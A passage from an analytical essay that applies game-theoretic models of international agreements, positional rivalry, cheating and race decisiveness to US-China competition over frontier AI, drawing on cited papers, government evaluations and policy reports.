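| US officials reject a moratorium | They prefer the race | They doubt that anyone could enforce a deal | They expect China to race |
| Dialogue and incident channel | Prevents accidents during the race | Prevents accidents and might lead to enforceable limits | Also helps each side learn what the other wants |
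| White House Accord | Makes the race safer | Makes the race safer | Auditors could later show that companies are holding back |
| Qiushi essay | Hard to explain, unless it is only rhetoric | Shows that China would gain from a deal | Shows that China might stop if others did |
| Pledge on military decisions | Costs little in the race | Costs little in the race | Builds some trust |
| Chip controls | Slow the rival | Slow the rival | Guard against a rival that is expected to race |

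Most of these actions are consistent with all three games. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and continued their arms race for decades, so a warning channel is compatible with any of the three. The military pledge may not require trust, because a government has its own reasons for not letting a machine start a war, whatever its rival does. Bessent said the pledge had nothing to do with competition.

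Johnson's objection to a moratorium that would let China get ahead is an argument against stopping alone, which a state in a trust game would also refuse to do. Kratsios's remark is better evidence of deadlock, because he ruled out the kind of international body that might enforce a mutual limit. But two countries can inspect each other without a global authority, as the United States and Russia did under New START, the nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails is harder to reconcile with a trust game, although he may have assumed that China would not add any.

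The chip sales suggest that the American government values its lead but will sell part of it. A quarter of Nvidia's revenue from the H200 would be too little compensation if the government thought a few months' advantage would decide who ruled the world. The administration may have believed that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology and so protect the lead in another way. Officials have also disagreed about chip restrictions. Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over them before playing those differences down in November. When officials disagree about how much a lead is worth, they may be acting on different payoffs, and foreign governments will find it hard to tell whose view will prevail.

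The Qiushi essay is the strongest sign that China is not in deadlock. The journal's main readers are Party officials, so it is a less obvious place than a summit to give foreigners false reassurance. A government that believed the essay's warning would have good reason to want a mutual limit. But the essay is not a policy decision, and its warning also supports China's long-standing demand for a larger role in writing global rules.

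The company heads say they are willing to slow down together, which is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. A company could show which one applies to it by letting outsiders confirm its pace and slowing first for a fixed period, but that would be expensive if its rivals didn't follow. Governments might also overrule companies that wanted to slow down.

Britain has no lead to protect and is not close to taking one, so it can propose limits without arousing the suspicion that an American proposal would. But its willingness to accept limits shows little about whether the United States and China would. Independent checks are the part of the Manchester Compact most likely to show what those two countries would accept. If Britain proposed checks that could confirm how fast the leading developers were moving, the United States and China would have to accept or refuse them,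 and a refusal from either would be much better evidence of deadlock than anything that country's officials said in 2026.

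## How competition for position changes the size of a stable agreement

Free riding alone limits a stable agreement to three members. In a race to build frontier AI, a state that stays out also gains ground on every rival that joined, which gives it another reason not to join. Even so, in a simple extension of the model, a small positional stake leaves the limit at three, and a large one can bring in all the rivals, though members then have far more to gain by cheating.

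### Adding a loss of position

The extension is a homemade illustration, not a published model. As before, there are n identical states. State i holds back by qᵢ at a cost of qᵢ²/2, and each unit of restraint by anyone gives every state a benefit b. Now suppose that a state also loses s for each unit by which its own restraint exceeds the average restraint of the others. Its payoff is

bQ − qᵢ²/2 − s(qᵢ − average restraint of the others).

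If a state holds back by 4 while the others average 1, it loses 3s. If it holds back by less than the others' average, the last term becomes a gain. Grieco's formula compares two states' payoffs, while this one compares how much AI development each state has given up, because a country's military standing depends on what its AI can do rather than on how content its citizens are.

An outsider already holding back by q units gains b in safety from one more unit, but gives up about q and loses s in position. It therefore holds back by b − s units, or not at all if s is larger than b.

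The k members of an agreement choose what is best for them as a group. When one of them holds back by another unit, it loses s, and each of the other n − 1 states gains s/(n − 1). Fellow members receive k − 1 of those shares, so that part of the loss stays within the group and cancels out. The group as a whole loses only what goes to outsiders, which is s(n − k)/(n − 1). Each member therefore restrains itself by

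kb − s(n − k)/(n − 1),

or by nothing if this is negative. When every state has joined, n − k is zero and the positional loss disappears, however large s is.

### A small stake leaves the limit at three

As long as s is below b, every state holds back a little even outside the agreement. Another state's restraint is now worth more to it than b, because that restraint also improves its own position. Call the value of one such unit v:

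v = b + s/(n − 1).

A member's restraint can then take the form b − s + (k − 1)v. An outsider's restraint is b − s, so membership adds (k − 1)v.

A member that leaves saves the cost of this extra restraint but loses the small benefit that the restraint brought it directly. The net saving is (k − 1)²v²/2. But the k − 1 members that remain each reduce their restraint by v, and each unit was worth v to the leaver, so it loses (k − 1)v². It stays if

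(k − 1)v² ≥ (k − 1)²v²/2,

which means that k can be at most 3. Since v cancels, s has no effect on the limit. Competition for position makes leaving more attractive, but it also makes the restraint that the leaver forfeits more valuable, and in this range the two effects offset each other exactly.

The agreement does become shallower. With five states and b = 1, when s is zero, the three members hold back by 3 units each and the two outsiders by 1 each, for a total of 11. When s is 0.5, the members hold back by 2.75 each and the outsiders by 0.5 each, for a total of 9.25.

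*Shaping Climate Cooperation* (Diamantoudi, Hnatyshyn and Sartzetakis, 2025), the closest published model, assumes that countries take pride in emitting less than the world average and feel shame when they emit more. Restraint then raises a country's standing, so s is in effect negative rather than positive. When members and outsiders choose their emissions at the same time, everyone emits less than they would without these feelings, but the stable agreement is no larger. The illustration gives the same result for a negative s.

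Diamantoudi and colleagues also find two exceptions. If the members move first and outsiders respond, concern for standing makes the stable agreement larger. If members care more about their standing than outsiders do, the agreement shrinks. The limit of three therefore depends on the order in which states act and on differences between them, even when the positional stake is small.

### A large stake can bring everyone in

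If s is larger than b, outsiders do not hold back at all, and small agreements may not either. Here are the results for five states with b = 1:

| Positional stake s | Restraint by an outsider | By each of 2 members | By each of 3 | By each of 4 | By each of 5 | Largest stable size | Total restraint at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.625 | 2.75 | 3.875 | 5 | 3 | 9.25 |
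| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

When s = 6, two members would gain 2 between them from each unit of restraint but lose 4.5 in position to the three outsiders, so they don't hold back. Three members would gain 3 and lose 3, so they don't hold back either. With four members the gain is 4 and the loss only 1.5, so each holds back by 2.5 and gets a payoff of about 3.1. If one of the four left, the other three would stop holding back and the leaver would end up with nothing, so none of them leaves.

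The fifth state does not join. It already benefits from 10 units of restraint by the others, worth 10 in safety and 15 in position, for a total of 25. As a member, it would get 12.5.

At s = 20, even four members would do nothing, because they would lose 5 per unit in position to the single outsider and gain only 4. An agreement therefore needs all five states. If all five join, each gets 12.5, and if any one leaves, they all get zero. The largest stable size rises from three to four when s reaches about 4.8, and from four to five at about 13.1.

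Earlier economic models also produced agreements among all countries, by assuming that an agreement collapses if any country leaves. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* traces this approach to work by Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens in the 1990s. The usual objection is that the remaining members would do better to carry on without the country that left. But when countries have a large stake in their relative position, the remaining members do best by abandoning the agreement too, so the threat of collapse is credible.

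A large agreement is also worth having here, unlike those in Barrett's paradox of cooperation. At s = 20, the five states get nothing without an agreement and 12.5 each with one, which is the most they could get. The large stake keeps states from acting in small groups, but it doesn't reduce their payoffs once all five have joined.

Getting started is harder, because at s = 20 a state that joins one, two or three others changes nothing. The group still won't hold back. No state loses by waiting, so the states could remain stuck without an effective agreement. Many treaties deal with this by taking effect only once a certain number of countries have ratified them, and economists have added such thresholds to their models. For AI, the threshold would also have to require ratification by the particular states that the others fear.

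These numbers also depend on what states compare themselves with. A government worried about military defeat may care more about its strongest rival than about the average one. If the loss is s times the difference between a state's own restraint and that of its least restrained rival, a single outsider does as much damage as several. The agreement of all five states then becomes stable when s is about 1.9, compared with 13.1 before. At s = 2, a member gets 12.5 and would get 12 if it left.

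### Leaving openly and cheating in secret

In the cases so far, a state has left the agreement openly and the others have adjusted. When a state cheats secretly, the others continue to hold back. The next table shows what happens if all five states agree to 5 units of restraint each and one of them cheats.

| Positional stake s | Payoff if all comply | Payoff to the cheater | Gain from cheating | Payoff to each of the others |
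|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 22.6 | 10.1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 30 | 17.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 120 | 107.5 | −17.5 |

At s = 20, a state that openly left would get zero, but one that cheated without anyone noticing would get 120: 100 from its improved position and 20 from the safety that the other four provide. The other four would be much worse off than if nobody had signed and every state had raced, which would give them zero.

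We can therefore use the stable size to work out who must join the agreement, but not to predict whether they will obey it. When the stake is large, every rival has good reason to want the agreement and an even better reason to break it. This may be why governments can sincerely call for mutual limits on a weapon while suspecting each other of building it.

Suppose a violation is detected after one period and everyone then races permanently. With no positional stake, a cheater gains 8 once and loses 8 in every later period, so it will comply if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. With a stake of s = 20, it gains 107.5 once and then loses only 12.5 per period, so it must value the next period about 90 percent as much as the present one. If the cheating goes unnoticed for longer, even 90 percent may not be enough, so a treaty with a large positional stake depends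 much more on monitoring than an environmental treaty does.

An agreement can also reduce what a cheater gains. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers proposals to build limits on AI development into chips. It suggests judging an agreement by how much the first state to break it would improve its chance of winning the race. In the illustration, a shallower agreement reduces the gain from cheating. If the five states promised 2 units each instead of 5, each would get 8 by complying and 48 by cheating at s = 20, so the gain from cheating would fall from 107.5 to 40. But each state would get only 8 from compliance, instead of the 12.5 it could have had under the deeper agreement.

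### When the least restrained state sets the level

The weakest-link case is the most promising when states have no positional stakes, because identical states can then sustain any common level of restraint up to b without a treaty.

Competition for position weakens this. Suppose all states hold back by q, and one considers reducing its restraint slightly. Per unit, it would lose b in safety, save q in costs and gain s in position. It refrains only if b is at least q + s, so the highest level that states can sustain on their own is

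b − s.

With b = 1 and s = 0.4, the ceiling is 0.6 instead of 1. If s is 1 or more, the only self-sustaining outcome is for every developer to race, even though they all know that one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

States would still be willing to sign a treaty that set restraint at b, since equal restraint leaves their relative positions unchanged. But the treaty would need enforcement. With b = 1 and no positional stake, each state gets 0.5 and cannot gain by cheating. If the positional stake s is 3, a cheater gets 3 instead of 0.5, because its gain in position outweighs the safety it destroys, including its own.

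When states differ, the one with the lowest b − s limits how much restraint an agreement can require. That state may worry more about catastrophe than others do. Suppose one state has b = 1 and no interest in position, while another has b = 3 and s = 2.5. The second cares three times as much about avoiding catastrophe, but it will hold back by at most 0.5, while the first will hold back by up to 1.

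### How free riding and rivalry reinforce each other

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two motives in a model of three competing AI companies. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three, but it also improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. One of the companies wins that prize however fast they all move, so it works like the positional stake above.

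The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies compete, they take 18 months to finish and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about 6 percent.

Gan then removes one motive at a time. If the prize goes to a random company, speed no longer helps anyone win it. The companies still count only a third of the danger that their own research adds, but they slow down enough to reduce the risk to 12 percent. If they compete for the prize but count all of that danger, the risk falls to 33 percent. Removing either motive eliminates much of the danger because each makes the other stronger. A smaller prize is enough to make racing worthwhile for a company that ignores two-thirds of the harm it causes.

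How much of the problem is due to rivalry therefore depends on which motive one removes first. Rivalry accounts for 91 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule if removed first, 39 percent if removed second, and 65 percent on average. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the average falls to 44 percent, and free riding becomes the larger cause.

These figures come from a scenario, not from measurements. The 75 percent risk is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that companies would spend half their computing power on research. The model also covers firms, which, unlike states, do not face conquest. Its more general lesson is that a government can act without first deciding whether AI is a free-rider problem or a contest for position, because weakening either motive helps.

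A voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would fail. At the slow pace, another month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard by only 0.25 percentage points, but a competing company would accept that delay only if it reduced the hazard by at least 8.3 points. If one company kept the pledge alone, its rivals would slow down somewhat, but the risk would fall only to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what a rule binding all three companies would achieve.

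### Altruism and dislike of inequality

Kolstad (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences*, models environmental agreements among countries that put some weight on the payoff of the worst-off country and on the total payoff of all countries. These preferences make stable agreements smaller.

In Kolstad's model, as in Karp and Simon's example of a pause, a country holds back either fully or not at all, and the stable agreement is the smallest one that makes restraint worthwhile for its members. Suppose there are ten selfish countries, and each unit of restraint costs the country that provides it 1 and brings every country 0.3. The stable size is then four, because four members' restraint brings each of them 1.2 at a cost of 1. If each country instead puts 80 percent of the weight on its own payoff, 10 percent on that of the worst-off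 country and 10 percent on the total, the stable size falls to two.

Concern for position has the opposite effect. If the same ten countries are selfish, but each also loses 1 for every unit by which its restraint exceeds the others' average, a group of four will no longer restrain itself. Each member would gain 0.2 as before but lose 0.67 in position. Members of a group of five would still lose slightly, and members of a group of six would gain, so the stable size rises from four to six. Kolstad regards the smaller agreements among kind countries as good news, because fewer countries have to agree before any restraint occurs. By the same reasoning, the larger agreements among rivals are partly bad news, because six countries must now agree before any of them restrains itself.

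Glaus and Winkler (2026), in *International Environmental Agreements under Other-regarding Preferences*, assume that countries dislike inequality, whether they are behind or ahead. Members then do less because they resent carrying the burden, and outsiders do more because they are uncomfortable doing better than the members. The stable agreement can grow, though usually only a little, and most of the improvement comes from the outsiders. An outsider in an arms race, by contrast, is pleased to be ahead, and in the illustration it holds back less as s rises.

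Small changes in these assumptions can produce very different agreements. Kolstad notes that Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl found in 2009 that some forms of inequality aversion could sustain an agreement that included everyone. Diamantoudi and colleagues describe a similar disagreement about altruism. One study found that a modest amount could sustain an agreement among all countries. Another extended the same model so that altruism affected how much countries emitted as well as whether they joined, and found no stable agreement with more than six members. The exact sizes in the illustration therefore deserve little weight. The mechanism behind them is more robust, since a state stays when its departure would lead the others to abandon restraint, and rivalry makes them quicker to do so.

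### Whether more rivals make agreement easier

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) makes the best-known argument that rivalry weakens as the number of competitors grows. It accepts that a concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but argues that this concern matters much less if the states were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still if there are more than two competitors.

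The forum post *Help your rivals when they are numerous* gives an example. A rival offers you a trade that brings it 2 and you 1. If it is your only rival, you fall behind by 1. If you have two rivals, their average gain is 1, the same as yours. If you have three, their average gain is about 0.67, which is less than yours. If you make the same trade with each of the three, you gain 3 and each of them gains 2.

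This reasoning works for trade because the partners gain on everyone outside the deal. Two states that hold back together don't lose ground to each other, but they fall behind every other rival. In the illustration, for each unit of restraint by a member of a two-state agreement, the pair loses nothing if they are the only rivals, half of s if there are three rivals in all, three-quarters if there are five and eight-ninths if there are ten. More rivals therefore make a deal between two states harder.

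Snidal's point does hold when nearly every state has joined, since a single outsider then matters less in a larger group. At s = 20, members lose 5 per unit of restraint to one outsider among five states, but only 2.2 to one among ten. Members of the larger group have less to fear from a state that leaves, but they are also less likely to give up restraint when it does, so it has less reason to stay. With five states, all five join and hold back by 5 units each, whereas with ten, the largest stable agreement has seven members, and each holds back by only a third of a unit.

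Scholars of international relations have disputed Snidal's result for other reasons. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a 1993 exchange among Grieco, Powell and Snidal, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realists' arguments instead of answering them. Snidal replied with a further proof that did not rely on the disputed assumptions.

A decade later, Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged two other assumptions. Mosher argued that states care about percentage gains. If a state with 100 units of power and one with 20 each gain 5, the first grows by 5 percent and the second by 25 percent. Mosher also argued that new states now appear mainly when an existing one breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. Under these assumptions, concern about relative gains can still obstruct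 cooperation as the number of states rises.

Mosher's first point applies more readily to AI than the second does. If new chips were divided equally, a laggard with a tenth of the leader's computing power would gain far more proportionally, so the leader might object. But new AI powers are likely to emerge because existing states catch up, not because the leaders break apart.

In *Trading with the Enemy* (1996), Liberman sided with Snidal on trade. When there are several great powers and alliances shift easily, a state can't be sure that refusing to cooperate will make it safer, partly because a rival may later become an ally. This argument is less reassuring if AI gives one state a lasting lead, since alliances may not have time to adjust.

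Other work suggests that adding participants can make conflict more likely. In the standard theory of war, two states that know each other's strength and can keep their promises always have some bargain that both prefer to fighting. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, showed that three states may have no such bargain, so war can break out even when these conditions hold. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), AI language models played a repeated game in which each side was tempted to strike first but all could gain from restraint. Having more than two players raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. Language models are poor substitutes for governments, so this is at most weak support for Gallop's result.

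In Gan's model, companies also race harder as their number grows. A company will accept one more month of delay only if the cumulative hazard falls by at least 5.0 percentage points when there are two companies, 8.3 when there are three and 10.6 when there are four. The threshold rises because each company accounts for a smaller share of the danger and can take the prize from more competitors. These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace stays the same as companies enter. If each newcomer instead adds its own danger, the incentive to compete peaks at three companies and then declines, although the overall risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies.

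### Why only near-peers count

All of these results depend on n, which should not be set at the number of countries in the world. The illustration treats every state as a rival of every other, but real rivalries exist between particular states. Pakistan built nuclear weapons because of India. The United States would worry if China moved ahead of it in AI, but would hardly notice if Portugal rose from fiftieth place to fortieth.

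The calculation should count only near-peers, meaning states close enough to overtake the leader if it stopped. Suppose a world of 190 states has five near-peers, and all five join an agreement. They lose no position that matters to them. Counting all 190 states as rivals would assign the members 98 percent of the full positional loss, because 185 of each member's 189 rivals would be outside the agreement. It would also exaggerate Snidal's effect, because one rival's gain would seem negligible among 189. Snidal allowed for this. He thought relative gains may still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states are the most central.

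Counting signatures is misleading for the same reason. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* describes a study of countries that differed in what they gained from emitting and what they suffered from pollution. Large stable agreements formed only when they included countries that contributed little to the common good. An AI treaty could likewise attract a hundred governments that have no frontier laboratories, but their signatures would do almost nothing to reassure the United States and China about each other.

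There may be as few as two near-peers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats the race as mainly one between two major states or blocs. If that is right, the size of a stable agreement is no longer an obstacle. Both states join whatever the value of s, because a pact of two leaves no rival outside. With b = 1, each holds back by 2 units and gets a payoff of 2. The only remaining obstacle is compliance, because cheating gains a state 0.5 if s is zero and 40 if s is 20.

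Competition for position can also increase the number of states in a stable agreement. Suppose a third state draws level with two that already have an agreement. The pair now loses s/2 in position for each unit of restraint by a member. With b = 1, each member reduces its restraint from 2 units to 1.5 if s is 1, and to zero if s is 4. If the newcomer joins, all three hold back by 3 units each. At s = 4 it has a strong reason to join, because it gets 4.5 as a member and nothing if it stays out and the other two go back to racing.

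Rivalries can also form a chain. A state that only China fears would still matter to the United States, because China would lose ground to that state if it held back with the United States, and might therefore refuse to do so. An agreement therefore needs every near-peer of any member, even those that some members regard as harmless. For example, if Britain developed frontier AI, the United States might not consider it a rival, but China probably would.

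## How large and lasting an advantage AI gives

The calculations so far took the positional stake as given, but the results depend heavily on its size. In the opening two-state example, cutting the stake from 3 to 1 would shrink the range of harms that produce a prisoner's dilemma by two-thirds. How much a state loses by falling behind depends on whether the leader can turn its lead into military force before others catch up, and on how much of the leader's new wealth reaches other countries.

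### How a short lead could become decisive

A lead of a few months means little in most technologies, but it may matter more in AI because AI can help to improve itself. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this argument before criticising it. According to the argument, once AI can do most of the work of AI researchers, each generation helps to build the next one faster. Large groups of AI systems then speed up the rest of science and industry, and whoever controls them turns the resulting economic and technological superiority into military superiority.

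Suppose two countries follow the same path, seven months apart. If AI improves by one level a month, the leader is seven levels ahead. If AI then speeds up research to three levels a month, the leader will soon be 21 levels ahead. The laggard then faces a much stronger opponent, even though it is still only seven months behind.

Such a lead would probably matter first in cyber operations, because attacking software requires no manufacturing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and American government institutes that test AI models evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3. One test was a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that required turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's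 software into working attacks, the American models gained full control of the target 20 times on average and Kimi K3 never did. A modest lead in general ability can therefore mean a large lead in a particular weapon. But the best open model of the previous month had reached only step 11 in the network attack, so the trailing models were improving quickly, and the simulated network had no defenders.

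A decisive advantage would also require overcoming a rival's nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might help an attacker find missiles and submarines, and how swarms of autonomous weapons might knock out the systems that command them.

### Why a lead might not be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI progress may be more gradual than people who favour racing often seem to imagine, with no level of AI that defeats everything below it. A system at level 30 could then overpower a rival at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. If a decisive advantage requires a gap of 15 levels, the 7-level lead in the example is too small and the 21-level lead is enough. Whether a lead grows that large depends largely on how much AI speeds up its own development, and for how long.

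Laggards can also keep the gap small. Catching up is usually cheaper than advancing the frontier, and a laggard can train its models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a determined major power. Experts generally put AI companies at security level 2 or 3. If theft cut the laggard's delay from seven months to one, it would be only 3 levels behind the leader even at the faster pace of research, though it would still need enough chips to run the stolen model.

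The leader also needs time to use its lead. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, concluded from the history of general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software. If building and fielding those weapons takes two years, a rival seven months behind will have the same AI before the leader has finished a third of that work. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, describes a similar delay in China. It judged leading Chinese models good enough to support intelligence analysis and war planning, but found that their power consumption and slow responses had kept them from wide military use.

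Nuclear forces are an especially hard target because an attacker has to find almost all of them. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all ten is only 35 percent. Even at 99 percent for each, it has about a 10 percent chance of missing at least one. These figures assume that the searches are independent. A breakthrough that exposed every submarine at once would be much more dangerous, but Fearon's doubt that AI will make a disarming attack safe looks reasonable until somebody demonstrates such a breakthrough.

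Like Katzke and Futerman, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect very fast progress to raise the risk of a loss of control, which would leave no country with the advantage. They think a decisive advantage is possible but less likely than advocates of racing suppose.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a small game. It starts as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because it may not bring a decisive advantage. With these payoffs, they say, racing is no longer the dominant choice. But a state still gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so any doubt about the rival favours racing. If racing alone were worth 2,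 a state would hold back once it thought its rival more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attach little weight to the exact numbers, and they argue that cooperation has further benefits, which could make holding back the better choice.

### What a close race does to safety

How much a lead helps a state win the race is a separate matter from how much winning is worth. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use the term "decisiveness" for the first. In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. State 1's chance of winning follows the same curve as in the model by Roussel and colleagues, with decisiveness, m, in place of 1/σ:

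P = 1/(1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' performance. When m is low, luck matters most. When it is high, even a tiny lead is almost sure to win.

Each state chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus s, so more safety slows it down. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with zero. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η. Emery-Xu and colleagues call η "enmity", and it plays the same role as the positional stake.

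The case of two equally capable states that know they are equal has a simple solution. A little more safety helps a state in the half of cases that it wins, so each unit is worth 1/2. It also lowers the state's chance of winning by m/4 per unit, and winning is worth ηs more than losing. The state stops where the two balance, at

s = 2/(mη),

or at 1 if that is smaller.

| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster between equals, η = 0.9 | Risk of disaster between equals, η = 0.3 |
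|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 56% | 0% |
| 10 | 73% | 78% | 33% |
| 50 | 99% | 96% | 87% |

The risks are this high because states in the model can trade away all their safety for speed, so these risks are not forecasts. But the formula multiplies decisiveness by the stake, so halving either one improves safety by the same amount. A government can probably do more about the stake.

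The table assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are equally dangerous, free riding raises the risk at m = 5 and η = 0.9 from 56 to 76 percent, because half the benefit of a state's caution now comes from making its rival's victory safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It greatly increased its spending, and later carried out the first test even though some of its physicists still worried the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which could explain the haste equally well.

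Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart and cut corners on safety when they learn they are close. In one of the paper's examples, with η at 0.9, open information is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. Public rankings that show American and Chinese models almost level could therefore make a highly decisive race more dangerous.

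A state that is behind may also gamble, as the laggard did in Roussel and colleagues' model. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard deploys a risky technology before catching up only if it is highly hostile to the leader and fairly close behind. Suppose a disaster harms each side by 1 and losing the race harms the loser by e. A capable laggard has a 10 percent chance of winning if it waits. If it deploys at once, it has a 40 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Its expected harm is 0.9e if it waits and 0.2 + 0.4e if it deploys, so it gambles if e is above 0.4. A weaker laggard might have no chance of winning if it waits and a 10 percent chance if it deploys, with the same risk of disaster. It gambles only if e is above 0.67.

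Making the technology safer can backfire here. If e is 0.3, the capable laggard at first waits. But if safety research halves the risk of disaster to 10 percent and the laggard's chance of winning stays at 40 percent, it gambles whenever e is above 0.25. The laggard therefore starts gambling, which creates a 10 percent risk of disaster when nobody was using the technology recklessly before. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call this risk compensation. Making a loss less harmful does not have this drawback in this example.

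### When a rival's growth is a loss

Economic growth doesn't set countries against each other the way military power does. If American AI discovers a drug, Chinese patients may eventually take it, and if AI makes Chinese factories more efficient, American customers pay less. The benefits of AI models themselves also cross borders. *Red Lines* found that Chinese models sold for as little as a seventeenth of the price of comparable American ones, which hurts American AI companies but helps the many American companies that use AI.

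A state can lose from a rival's growth if the rival spends enough of its new income on its armed forces. Suppose AI raises a rival's income by 100 and another state gains 10 of that through cheaper goods and new inventions, but loses security worth 3 for each unit the rival adds to its military spending. If the rival spends 2 percent of its new income this way, the state loses 6 and comes out 4 ahead, but at 5 percent it loses 15 and comes out 5 behind.

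Besides funding an army, a country can turn wealth into power by supplying the AI that other economies run on. It could then threaten to cut off that supply, as the United States already restricts chip exports. *Red Lines* warns of this kind of dependence on Chinese models. The risk is smaller with models that anyone can download, because the supplier can't take back copies that others already have.

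### Inventing AI and putting it to use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, which takes decades, rather than by inventing it first. Before the First World War, Germany led in important areas of science such as chemistry, but the United States became the leading industrial power, partly because it had many engineers who could put new machines to use in ordinary industries.

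If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months at the frontier matters little, and a country could slow its frontier research without falling far behind. Its companies would have to keep adopting the AI they already had, which pacing in Parrack's sense allows.

The United States and China have sought an advantage from AI in different ways. According to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, American laboratories have concentrated on expensive frontier models, while China has favoured open models and rapid deployment. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, described the Chinese government's "AI Plus" programme, which aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and public services.

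Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, took the opposite view in 2025, arguing that AI could let one country outgrow all the others without conquering any of them. Two economies that both grow by 5 percent a year keep the same relative size. But if AI can replace workers and researchers, a larger economy can build more AI systems and so grow faster. Suppose the leader's economy starts at 1 and the laggard's at 0.8, and each grows at an annual rate of 5 percent times its current size. The leader's economy is 1.25 times as large at first, 1.5 times after 10 years, twice after 15 years and six times after 19 years.

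This calculation cannot hold for long, since the leader's economy would become infinite in year 20. Limits on energy, land and raw materials would slow growth well before then. The calculation also assumes that each country's growth depends only on its own economy. If the laggard could copy the leader's technology after a short delay, its growth would speed up too and the gap might stop widening. Ding's argument also has a weakness, because past technologies could not install themselves, while AI systems that redesigned factories and retrained their staff might spread in years rather than decades. Both arguments therefore depend largely on how fast AI spreads between countries compared with how fast it changes the economy that has it first, which is unknown.

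### How far apart the United States and China are

Estimates of the capability gap between American and Chinese models range from almost nothing to most of a year. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many standard tests into one index. CAISI (2026), the American institute that helped test Kimi K3, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American ones. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) dates the Stanford AI Index figure that Global Times cited. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives a figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service.

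| Period | Source | Measure | China's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Time for Chinese models to match American ones on the index | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| March 2026 | Business Today | Lead of the top American model | 2.7 percent |
| April 2026 | CAISI | Position on a scale built from 16 benchmarks and 35 models | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* | Shortfall in performance | 6 percent, down from 9 in May |

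CAISI found that DeepSeek's model was about as good as American models released eight months earlier, whereas the gap was about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI estimates how hard each task is and how able each model is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Some of its tests are not public, so developers can't prepare for them.

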